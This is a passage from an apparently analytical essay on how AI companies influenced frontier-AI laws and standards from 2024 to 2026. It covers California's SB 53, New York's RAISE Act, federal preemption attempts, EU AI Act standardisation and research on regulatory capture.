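Technology companies blocked a bill in 2025 and accepted a similar one in 2026, after a widely reported death and the threat of a public vote. That supports Culpepper's claim. But the companies kept some control over the details, as William Gormley's scheme would suggest for an issue that is both salient and complex. OpenAI may also have preferred this law to a stricter one. LAist reports speculation among advocates that the company first approached Common Sense Media because it feared a ban like Australia's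 on social media for children under 16.

### Policy after the elections

Leading the Future's donors lost elections but may still get the policies they want. In September, while candidates were arguing about data centres, technology companies were trying to write state chatbot rules that would exempt some of their key products (McQue, 2026, *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country*).

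The threat of spending may also influence legislators who never face any. White argues that super PACs get much of their leverage in Congress from legislators' fear of them, and that the crypto industry's losses have reduced that fear. Legislators could see the Bores race as a reason to fear the spending or as a reason not to. Bores drew $8.1 million in opposing spending for writing an AI law, and he lost. But he also drew about $15 million in support, and the candidate who beat him had campaigned on AI safety too.

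Suppose the author of an AI bill has a 5% chance of facing such a campaign, and the campaign would cut the author's chance of winning the next election by 20 percentage points. The risk then lowers the author's chance of winning by one percentage point on average. That is small, but it could still outweigh the benefit of sponsoring a bill on how companies test their models, if hardly any voters would notice the bill. A bill to protect children from chatbots would bring more credit from voters, so the same threat should be less effective against it.

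Deterrence is hard to observe because nobody keeps a record of the bills that legislators decide not to write. Researchers could test for it by checking whether state legislators who hoped to run for Congress sponsored fewer AI safety bills after June 2026 than colleagues who planned to retire. Leading the Future still has about $20 million, so it can renew the threat at the next election.

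## Laws on frontier AI as attention rose

In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill to make the largest AI developers test their models for catastrophic risks. A year later he signed a milder one. New York's legislature passed a stricter bill in June 2025, then agreed to replace most of it with California's text. Attempts to override such state laws kept failing in Congress, and each new proposal covered fewer state laws.

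Rising attention may have kept the companies from getting what they wanted, or it may only have helped to block bills, while industry and a few officials decided the wording of the laws that passed.

### California's two safety bills

State senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 would have required companies that spent more than $100 million training a model to run safety tests, write safety plans and answer to a new state agency. The state could have sued them before anyone was harmed.

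Business associations opposed such a law. The US Chamber of Commerce called the requirements premature and asked for a veto in *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024). In July, Anthropic (2024) offered to support the bill if legislators made a long list of changes. It wanted them to drop the new agency, let companies decide what their plans contained, and give companies 15 days instead of 72 hours to report safety incidents. In return, a company would share liability if a poor plan contributed to a catastrophe.

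Legislators accepted many of these requests. They removed the agency from the bill and narrowed the state's power to sue before any harm occurred, but kept compulsory audits. In an August letter to Newsom, Anthropic (2024) described the new text as halfway between the original bill and its own version, and said the benefits "likely outweigh" the costs. House Science Committee Democrats (2024) still saw substantial problems with it. Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. According to SiliconANGLE's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom shoots down divisive AI safety bill SB 1047* (2024), he objected that the bill applied strict standards to large systems even when they performed basic functions.

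Brice (2024), in *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill*, describes intense lobbying over SB 1047 and a fierce debate within the tech community, but the bill was probably not salient to the wider public. Newsom's veto therefore fits Culpepper's claim that business tends to win when public attention is low. However, members of Congress from his own party also opposed the bill, and he may have agreed with them.

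Wiener's next attempt, SB 53, became law in September 2025. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks, and to report critical incidents to the state. San Francisco Public Press reports that late amendments cut fines, narrowed whistleblower protections, loosened the reporting rules and removed outside audits. Anthropic, the only major AI company to support the bill publicly, spent $200,000 lobbying to influence it.

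The law has the 15-day deadline that Anthropic had requested a year earlier, and it lets companies write their own plans. These terms show that Anthropic liked much of the law, but they don't prove that the company influenced it. After one veto, Wiener needed a text that Newsom would sign, so he might have weakened the bill without being asked. The letters that could settle the question are not public. Wiener did not answer the newspaper's request for records of his contacts with industry, and legislative officials declined to release any.

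The wording lets a company comply while revealing little. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, gives the example of Elon Musk's company xAI, which published a framework that describes its precautions only in general terms. California has no realistic way to demand the detail that xAI's competitors usually provide.

### New York rewrites a bill after passing it

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, by Alex Bores and state senator Andrew Gounardes, in June 2025. Industry groups had lobbied against it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Groups Ramp Up Lobbying With NY Gov. Hochul on AI Measure* (2025). They then lobbied Governor Kathy Hochul.

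A New York governor can sign a bill on condition that legislators amend it afterwards. MultiState (2025) reports that Hochul had used these "chapter amendments" on about one in seven bills. No law requires legislators to pass the agreed amendments once the governor has signed, but no legislature has failed to do so.

Supporters and opponents of the act both courted Hochul. San Francisco Public Press reports that a group backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for online advertisements and text messages warning that the act would destroy jobs. Bores co-hosted a fundraiser that brought in nearly $250,000 for Hochul's re-election. Hochul also raised money in San Francisco with help from a major backer of the super PAC opposing Bores.

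In December Hochul proposed replacing the whole act with SB 53, almost word for word, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) and Lapowsky's *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act*. City & State New York's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) describes what the sponsors recovered in negotiations, including the 72-hour reporting deadline and a new state office to oversee AI developers. Hochul signed the original act on 19 December and the amended version on 27 March 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

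The table draws on Lapowsky's account and on Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*.

| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act as passed | RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who has the main duties** | Frontier developers with revenue over $500 million | Developers spending over $100 million on computing | Frontier developers with revenue over $500 million |
| **Ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk** | No | Yes | No |
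| **Time to report an incident** | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| **Maximum fine** | $1 million | $10 million, then $30 million for repeat violations | $1 million, then $3 million |

The 72-hour deadline applies to fewer incidents than it seems to, because the amendments also narrowed what a company must report. Suppose a hacker steals a model's weights, the numbers that a computer needs to run it. Under the legislature's version, the developer had to report the theft whether or not anyone was hurt. Under the amended law, San Francisco Public Press explains, the developer must report it only if someone is killed or injured as a result, and by then it may be too late to prevent the harm.

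Polls found that 84% of New Yorkers supported the RAISE Act, and 73 of the 79 letters that legislators received were in favor of it. This support did not stop a chapter amendment from changing the bill's text. Few supporters would have known about the amendment, let alone voted against Hochul because of it.

Some of the evidence suggests that the companies did not write the amendments. Lapowsky's sources said Hochul's proposal went further than Tech:NYC, the local industry group, had requested. The group had preferred some of the act's wording to California's. In her signing memo, Hochul complained of broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She may have wanted one standard for New York and California. One of Lapowsky's sources guessed instead that the super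 PAC had scared her, but her spokesperson said that donations do not affect her decisions.

Whether the companies won also depends on what Hochul would otherwise have done. If she would have signed the act unchanged, the amendments reduced the maximum fine for a first violation by $9 million. If she would have vetoed it, the companies now face a fine of up to $1 million that New York would not have imposed. Tech:NYC (2025) warned that the original would squander the state's lead in AI. Six months later, Tech:NYC (2025) welcomed the signed version as a step towards consistent rules.

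### The attempts to override state laws

In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike a moratorium on state AI laws from a larger bill. According to Bullock, the moratorium would have overridden all state laws aimed specifically at AI and replaced them with essentially nothing. Republicans circulated similar language that November (Quinlan 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*), but it did not become law either.

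President Trump then acted without Congress, issuing an executive order on 11 December 2025 that created a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. Alan Butler, who runs the privacy group EPIC, said that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026).

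A lawsuit can change a law before a judge rules on it. In May 2026, while xAI and the Justice Department were suing over Colorado's 2024 AI Act, the state replaced it with a weaker law. Colorado had already amended the act once, so the lawsuits may only have sped up the change.

In Congress, the Republican Jay Obernolte spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept preemption. Lori Trahan eventually agreed. She wrote that she backed the bill because of Mythos, a model Anthropic had announced in April 2026 that had unprecedented hacking abilities. Their draft, published in June, offered national rules on transparency, incident reporting and audits. In exchange, states would lose the power to regulate AI development for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported.

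By July they had turned the frontier safety part into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which would override fewer state laws. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a new Illinois law as the laws the bill would override. On 19 November, two weeks after Democrats won control of Congress, Trahan called for "floor preemption", under which states could keep any law more protective than the federal one.

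| Proposal | State AI laws it would override | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | All those aimed specifically at AI | Struck out by the Senate |
| Executive order, December 2025 | None directly, but it threatens lawsuits and loss of funds | Signed, with no court ruling on its legal theory |
| Obernolte–Trahan draft, June 2026 | Those specifically regulating AI development, for three years | Replaced by a narrower bill |
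| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | New duties on developers in three areas of frontier safety | Introduced, not passed |
| Trahan's revision, November 2026 | Only those weaker than the federal rules | Proposed |

No federal statute overrides state laws on frontier AI, so SB 53 remains in force. The FRONTIER Act will lapse in January unless the outgoing Congress passes it. Democrats will control both chambers of the new Congress.

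To get a national standard, companies would now also have to accept stricter rules. SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation, while fines under the FRONTIER Act could reach $1 million per violation *per day*, or $10 million for a ten-day violation. Large developers would need annual audits, a requirement California had dropped. The act's summary also lists the theft of model weights as a reportable incident, without requiring that anyone be hurt. The commerce secretary could suspend the use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

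A much more publicized proposal, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, has not become law so far. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced it in September 2026. Reason magazine reported in November that it would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development. Its sponsors may care more about changing the debate than about passing the bill this year, but the bill shows that a well-known politician and a worried public are not enough to pass a law.

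### Did attention cost the companies what they wanted?

The fights over federal preemption of state AI laws are the best evidence that public attention limited AI companies' power. Companies and investors sought a change in the law that would let Congress override the states, but as AI became more prominent in 2026, each new proposal in Congress would have overridden fewer state laws than the last. If attention made any change easier, companies and investors should have come closer to getting the one they wanted.

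But voters may not have been responsible. Smith (2026) notes in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* that AI was rarely the headline issue in the midterms, and the Democrats would have gained bargaining power in Congress whatever caused their victory. Mythos also changed what officials believed. Bullock points out that the Trump administration had spent months dismissing the national security risks of AI. After the Mythos announcement, it set up a voluntary programme to test models before release. In June it used export controls to bar foreigners from a related model, Fable 5, which in practice forced Anthropic to withdraw the model from the public. Officials did this because they were alarmed about security, without pressure from a campaign or election.

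The 99 to 1 vote is weaker evidence of opposition to the moratorium than it seems, because once senators can see that a proposal will lose, even its supporters have little reason to vote for it. The moratorium's opponents were organised groups with separate grievances, ranging from Nashville artists to people who fear that AI will cause a catastrophe. They were closer to a collection of issue publics than to the average voter.

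The state laws fit the idea of a private settlement better. In California and New York, legislators weakened the bills late, after they had attracted broad support, in negotiations the public could not follow. But Illinois's 2026 law requires outside audits, so the text does not always move towards what companies prefer. Its audit rules are vague, however, and companies could still get the audits they want. Bullock expects auditors to compete to be the least troublesome, because the AI companies choose and pay them.

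Attention seems to have mattered most for stopping a sweeping federal override, and least for the definitions in a bill that was going to pass anyway. With so few bills, that pattern could be due to chance. Businesses were also divided. Anthropic supported SB 53, and its largest competitors did not.

### Should safety rules be made quietly?

In *Seductive Salience*, Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, argues that people who want stricter AI rules are usually wrong to hope, as many do, that more voters will come to care about the issue. Once an issue becomes prominent, he argues, politicians attach it to fights they are already having, about jobs, children or the power of large corporations. What happens next depends more on inflation and the national mood than on what AI models can do. Public attention therefore makes a law more likely but its content harder to predict.

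Leicht accepts this gamble for some purposes. Large-scale redistribution to workers who lose their jobs could never pass quietly. Attention is also good for blocking proposals such as the moratorium, whose opponents did not have to agree on a replacement. But technical safety rules need precision, and an almost-right rule may do more harm than good. A heavy-handed restriction on releasing models, for example, might lead companies to use their most powerful systems only internally, where the public has less control over them.

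Leicht therefore suggests that industry and safety advocates use their political money to keep such subjects off the agenda for a while and negotiate a compromise. As an example of what happens otherwise, he cites an earlier bill from Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, which he considers so incoherent that even its supporters defend it only as a way to send a message.

Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, shares the worry about laws written in alarm. He describes a pattern, from the printing press to ChatGPT, in which people marvel at a technology, then fear it, then regulate it badly. But he also expects large technology companies to capture rules written specifically for technology, and would rather rely on courts and general law. If he is right, drafting such rules while the public pays little attention could make capture worse, because fewer people would object.

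Quiet negotiation does not guarantee precise laws either. Obernolte and Trahan worked on their draft for months, and it still would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating" AI development, a phrase that no existing preemption statute uses. Bullock thought courts might read it broadly enough to strike down child-safety rules for chatbots. The sponsors published the draft, specialists criticised it, and the July bill was narrower. Most voters never heard about any of this. Leicht argues for low salience, which is compatible with publishing drafts and inviting criticism. The late changes to SB 53 and the RAISE Act also had low salience but received little outside scrutiny, and the result was a reporting rule under which the theft of a model can go unreported.

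The main reply to Leicht is that companies have little reason to compromise unless the public might force something worse on them. Suppose a negotiated safety law would cost a company $3 billion and a law passed in response to public anger would cost it $10 billion. The company should negotiate if it thinks the chance of the second law is above 30%. If advocates agree to keep quiet and that chance falls to 10%, the expected cost of resisting is only $1 billion, so the company should resist.

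Leicht anticipates this and calls it rational for advocates to raise the alarm when industry refuses every compromise. He warns companies that refusing will gain them a few months of freedom but lead to much harsher rules later. Since both sides can see public anger coming, he thinks the threat alone is enough. He adds that safety advocates have money, expertise and access to policymakers, unlike a few poor charities facing the tobacco industry.

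New York's experience counts against that view. Supporters of the RAISE Act had expert backing, money for the governor's campaign and the support of 84% of the public, but they lost the ban on releasing dangerous models once the bargaining became private. The Obernolte–Trahan negotiations are more encouraging, because a Republican who had supported the moratorium sponsored audits and emergency powers. But the talks came after Mythos had frightened officials. A threat also weakens if nobody acts on it, so some advocates probably have to keep campaigning to give the others bargaining power.

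There is also a democratic objection that people who will live with the risks of AI should have a say in the rules, even if experts find their contribution clumsy. Leicht says this concern keeps him up at night. He replies that voters elect representatives to work on hard problems and can judge the results afterwards. He asks only for time, until roughly the next presidential election.

That fairly describes how most law gets made, but it assumes that voters can find out what their representatives did. In California, they cannot see who asked for the changes to SB 53. In New York, the sponsors' press release on the day Hochul signed the RAISE Act called its protections "nation-leading" and did not mention the agreement to rewrite it. Legislators could answer much of the objection without a noisy campaign by publishing each late amendment with the name of whoever requested it.

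## Technical rule-making on AI that few people watch

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires companies to reduce certain risks to an "acceptable" level but doesn't specify what level is acceptable. Specialists on standards committees are deciding much of that, and most companies will then check their own compliance. Because AI is constantly in the news, this process is a good test of whether technical complexity still keeps decisions from getting public attention.

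### From a general duty to a company's own assessment

*AI Act*, the European Commission's overview of the law, lists software that sorts job applicants' CVs among "high-risk" uses, along with credit scoring and AI that marks exams. A company that sells such software must manage risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, but the Act doesn't specify how much bias a hiring tool may have.

Most sellers will probably rely on a harmonised standard, a technical document that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Authorities presume that a company following an approved standard complies with the matching part of the Act. Companies may comply in other ways, but Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) explains that following a standard is the easiest. Two private bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are writing the AI standards in a joint committee called JTC 21.

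| Step | Who takes part | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|
| **The Act sets a duty** | The European Parliament and national governments | Debates and votes |
| **JTC 21 drafts a standard** | Experts from companies, consultancies, public bodies, universities and civil society, with Commission officials as observers | No published agendas, minutes or list of members |
| **Public enquiry** | Anyone with a stake in a member country can comment | The draft |
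| **Review** | Commission officials accept or reject the standard, and Parliament or governments can object later | The approved standard |
| **Assessment of the product** | For most high-risk systems, the company itself | A CE mark, which declares that the product complies |

The wording of a standard can determine whether a product passes. Suppose a company's software shortlists 30% of male applicants and 20% of equally qualified women. The product could pass if the standard only requires the company to measure the gap, record it and consider remedies, but would fail if the standard caps the gap at five percentage points. Sebastian Hallensleben, who chaired JTC 21, told Corporate Europe Observatory that standards bodies tend to focus on process, which makes it harder to enforce an outcome.

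### Who writes the standards

Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, searched LinkedIn and other public sources and found 143 people who said they worked on JTC 21. Of these, 54 represented companies and 24 consultancies, together 55% of the total. Another 16% came from universities and think tanks, and 9% from civil society.

In January 2025 the European Commission agreed that industry was still in the majority among the experts. But in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, it cited a questionnaire showing that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half.

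The two counts may differ partly because they classify consultants differently. If the 24 consultants in Corporate Europe Observatory's sample had called themselves independent, companies would make up only 38% of it. Neither count is reliable, since one covers only people who advertise their committee work and the other only people who answered a questionnaire about inclusiveness. The Commission has no official figures, and the committee's online platform lists only the national standards body that appointed each expert.

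Headcounts also don't reflect some of the companies' advantages. A multinational with offices in several countries can have employees in several national delegations. One anonymous expert recalled people from seven countries making very similar points, before realising that "they all have the same line manager". Companies that already have internal policies on AI risk can offer them as a first draft of the rules.

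But other participants have some power too. A body representing small businesses leads the working group drafting the risk management standard. The EU gives consumer, environmental, union and small-business organisations about €4.2 million a year in total for work on standards of all kinds. ANEC's *Ongoing and past projects* describes a group of nine consumer experts from eight countries who follow the AI standards.

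The Commission also has its own experts. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the draft standards and found several problems, including the requirements' level of detail. They rejected an international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, as a way to meet the Act's rules on quality management, because its concept of "risk" differed from the Act's. Hallensleben had said that global companies wanted European standards to be as close as possible to international ones. Rejecting the international standard therefore resembles the German case on single-use plastics, in which officials restrained business on a quiet issue.

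The officials have less control over the drafting. They attend as observers without a vote, and the Commission says it can't interfere with the technical content of a standard that meets the law's requirements.

Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman about the secrecy. The Commission replied that draft standards aren't yet law and that publishing the committee's working papers would harm the standards bodies' commercial interests. In November 2026 the Ombudsman found no maladministration but encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more openness (European Ombudsman, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). The public can comment on drafts before they become law (ETUC, *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter*, 2025), but by then the committee has chosen the structure and main terms, and few people outside the field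 are likely to read the draft.

### Late standards and the "digital omnibus"

CEN and CENELEC missed the April 2025 deadline for the standards and a later one in August. By October 2026 they had published only one standard, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service keeps up to date.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed amendments to the AI Act, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, partly because the technical standards were late and companies would otherwise have had to obey the high-risk rules without them. Parliament approved the final text in June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026)). It took effect on 27 July, days before many of the high-risk rules were due to apply. The rules for uses such as CV-sorting now start in December 2027, 16 months later than planned, and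 those for AI built into regulated products start in August 2028.

From December 2026, the omnibus also bans AI tools that create sexual images of people without their consent. The headline of Parliament's press release gave the ban and the "simplification measures" equal prominence. The ban, which voters can easily understand, made the law stricter. The timetable for technical standards, which few voters are likely to follow, gave companies more time. Culpepper's argument would predict both results.

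But the delay isn't clear evidence of business influence. The committee's job was unusually hard because earlier harmonised standards dealt with product safety, while these must also protect fundamental rights. Companies also have a reason to want the standards on time, since without them they can't be sure how to comply. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding, and that the omnibus allowed more time without fixing this problem.

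If the standards are late again, the Commission may publish guidance instead. Dickinson warns that when formal rule-making becomes slow, agencies turn to guidance and informal enforcement, which are less transparent. He was writing about American agencies, but the same could happen in Brussels.

### The code of practice for general-purpose models

Frontier AI companies have separate duties under the Act, which requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon. As of October 2026, the Commission had not asked for standards on these duties. It refers companies to a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, which independent experts drafted after consulting companies, academics and civil society.

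Under the code, a company sets its own criteria for when a systemic risk is acceptable and judges its models against them, though the Commission's AI Office can challenge its reasoning. California's SB 53 works in a similar way.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, while Meta refused. Following the code doesn't give a company the legal presumption of compliance that following a harmonised standard does. In February 2026 the Ombudsman opened an inquiry into possible discrepancies between the code and the Commission's guidelines on the Act, according to Digital Policy Alert.

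### What experts feared in 2024

For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues conducted 17 interviews with policy experts in early 2024 about regulatory capture in the United States. At the time, none of the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union was yet enforcing rules on general-purpose AI. The researchers define capture as a policy that both harms the public interest and results from industry influence. They interviewed people from government, universities and civil society, among others, but nobody working for a company that develops general-purpose models.

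Most interviewees did not think that companies had captured American AI policy, but many worried about how much influence companies had. They mainly feared weak rules or none at all. Only three discussed companies using regulation to keep out competitors, the classic form of capture. The most commonly mentioned channels of influence were these:

| Channel | Interviews | Example |
|---|---|---|
| **Agenda-setting** | 15 | Publishing voluntary safety policies that become the model for regulation |
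| **Advocacy** | 13 | Private meetings and dinners with officials |
| **Academic capture** | 10 | Funding university research, or supplying the computing power it needs |
| **Information management** | 9 | Withholding details of how a company trained a model |
| **Status** | 7 | Presenting only people who build AI as qualified to judge its risks |
| **Media capture** | 7 | Sponsoring articles and media events |

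These figures count the interviews in which a channel was treated as important and don't measure how much policy it changed. The interviewers also showed people a list of possible channels, which may have prompted some answers.

The interviews also help explain why companies might welcome complexity. A former congressional staff member said companies prefer to fight "in the technical weeds", and compared this to debating strategy with the military using the military's own statistics. Another interviewee said framing a political choice as technical can exclude civil society groups from it.

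Agenda-setting has continued since then. In 2023 Anthropic published a policy describing the safeguards it would adopt as its models became more capable. Both SB 53 and the European code now call for developers to write similar documents. Companies clearly influenced the form of the rules, but the public may still benefit. Regulators might have chosen the same approach anyway, because nobody yet knows which tests will suit the next generation of models.

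### Who gives regulators evidence

US federal agencies usually publish a proposed rule and invite comments on it. Companies could use this process to overwhelm officials with technical material that nobody else has the resources to check. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of this in 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI.

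The researchers collected 13,698 comments. They removed those under two pages, near-identical letters from campaigns and some other files, which left 2,664. They used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited, and checked its accuracy against about 100 comments they had labelled by hand. They then compared types of commenter, adjusting for comment length.

Businesses cited fewer sources than any other type of organisation. For a comment of typical length, the statistical model predicts about four citations from a business, seven from a trade association, and nine or ten from a government body, civil society group or university. Universities cited roughly eight times as many research articles as businesses did. Trade associations cited over three times as many legal sources as businesses, which suggests that companies leave some of the formal argument to their trade associations.

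Businesses weren't unusually likely to cite their own work either. 38 organisations, about 5% of those studied, produced 55% of all self-citations, and 13 of the 38 were civil society groups.

Tran and colleagues find little evidence that companies capture regulators through public comments alone. That seems right, but citations are a poor measure of how much useful information a comment contains. A company that reports unpublished results from testing its own model might cite nothing, yet tell officials more than a university comment with 20 references. Citing many sources also doesn't make a group impartial, since a campaigner can choose 20 papers that all support one side.

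The study also couldn't measure whether the comments changed any rules. Tran and colleagues cite earlier research showing that businesses have disproportionate influence on final rules. They also cite Alexander Love's study of 854 federal rules, in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came without any change to the binding text. Companies can also reach officials in other ways, such as lobbying and congressional hearings, where opponents may not be able to read or answer what they say.

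The excluded comments suggest that complexity doesn't always keep the public away. Individuals wrote at least 8,327 of the short ones. Some of the near-identical letters came from artists and small business owners who objected to AI companies training models on their work. People who expected to lose their livelihoods could find an obscure government consultation, especially if a campaign gave them a letter to send. They form an issue public, and there may be no similar group for rules on testing models for dangerous abilities.

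### Telling expertise from undue influence

Companies often have information that rule-makers need. A former congressional staff member told Wei and colleagues about experts from a cryptocurrency exchange who gave Congress "genuinely helpful information" mixed with points that suited their employer. Rules would be worse without such experts, but trusting them completely would let their employers decide what the rules should achieve.

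One practical test is whether someone without a stake can check the company's claims. Suppose a developer argues that a proposed safety test gives inconsistent results. If a government laboratory can confirm this by repeating the test, the developer has provided useful expertise, even though dropping the test would save it money. If the developer says only its confidential data show the problem, officials have to take its word. By this standard, information management is more worrying than ordinary lobbying, because it stops others from checking the company's claims.

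AI companies now face more people who can do such checks for rule-makers than the managers' organisations in Culpepper's book usually did. Governments have their own specialists, including those at the EU's AI Office and the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models. Well-funded safety groups employ researchers who can read a draft standard and propose better wording. These specialists and researchers make Gormley's "board room politics" harder to sustain, even if most voters never hear about the dispute.

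Still, outside testers and academics are not fully independent of AI companies. Testers often need a company's permission to examine a model before release, and academics may depend on companies for funding or computing power. One interviewee told Wei and colleagues of asking a group of researchers critical of corporate influence how many had ever been affiliated with Google's DeepMind, and a large share had.

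Rival companies can also challenge one another's claims, as small European firms might when a multinational says a requirement is impossible. But competitors have little reason to object to a vague standard that makes compliance easier for all of them.

To measure companies' influence on the European standards, researchers could compare each standard's first draft with its final version and trace who asked for each change. They could then rely less on counting seats to judge whether business won. But they would need minutes and participants' affiliations, which CEN and CENELEC don't publish.
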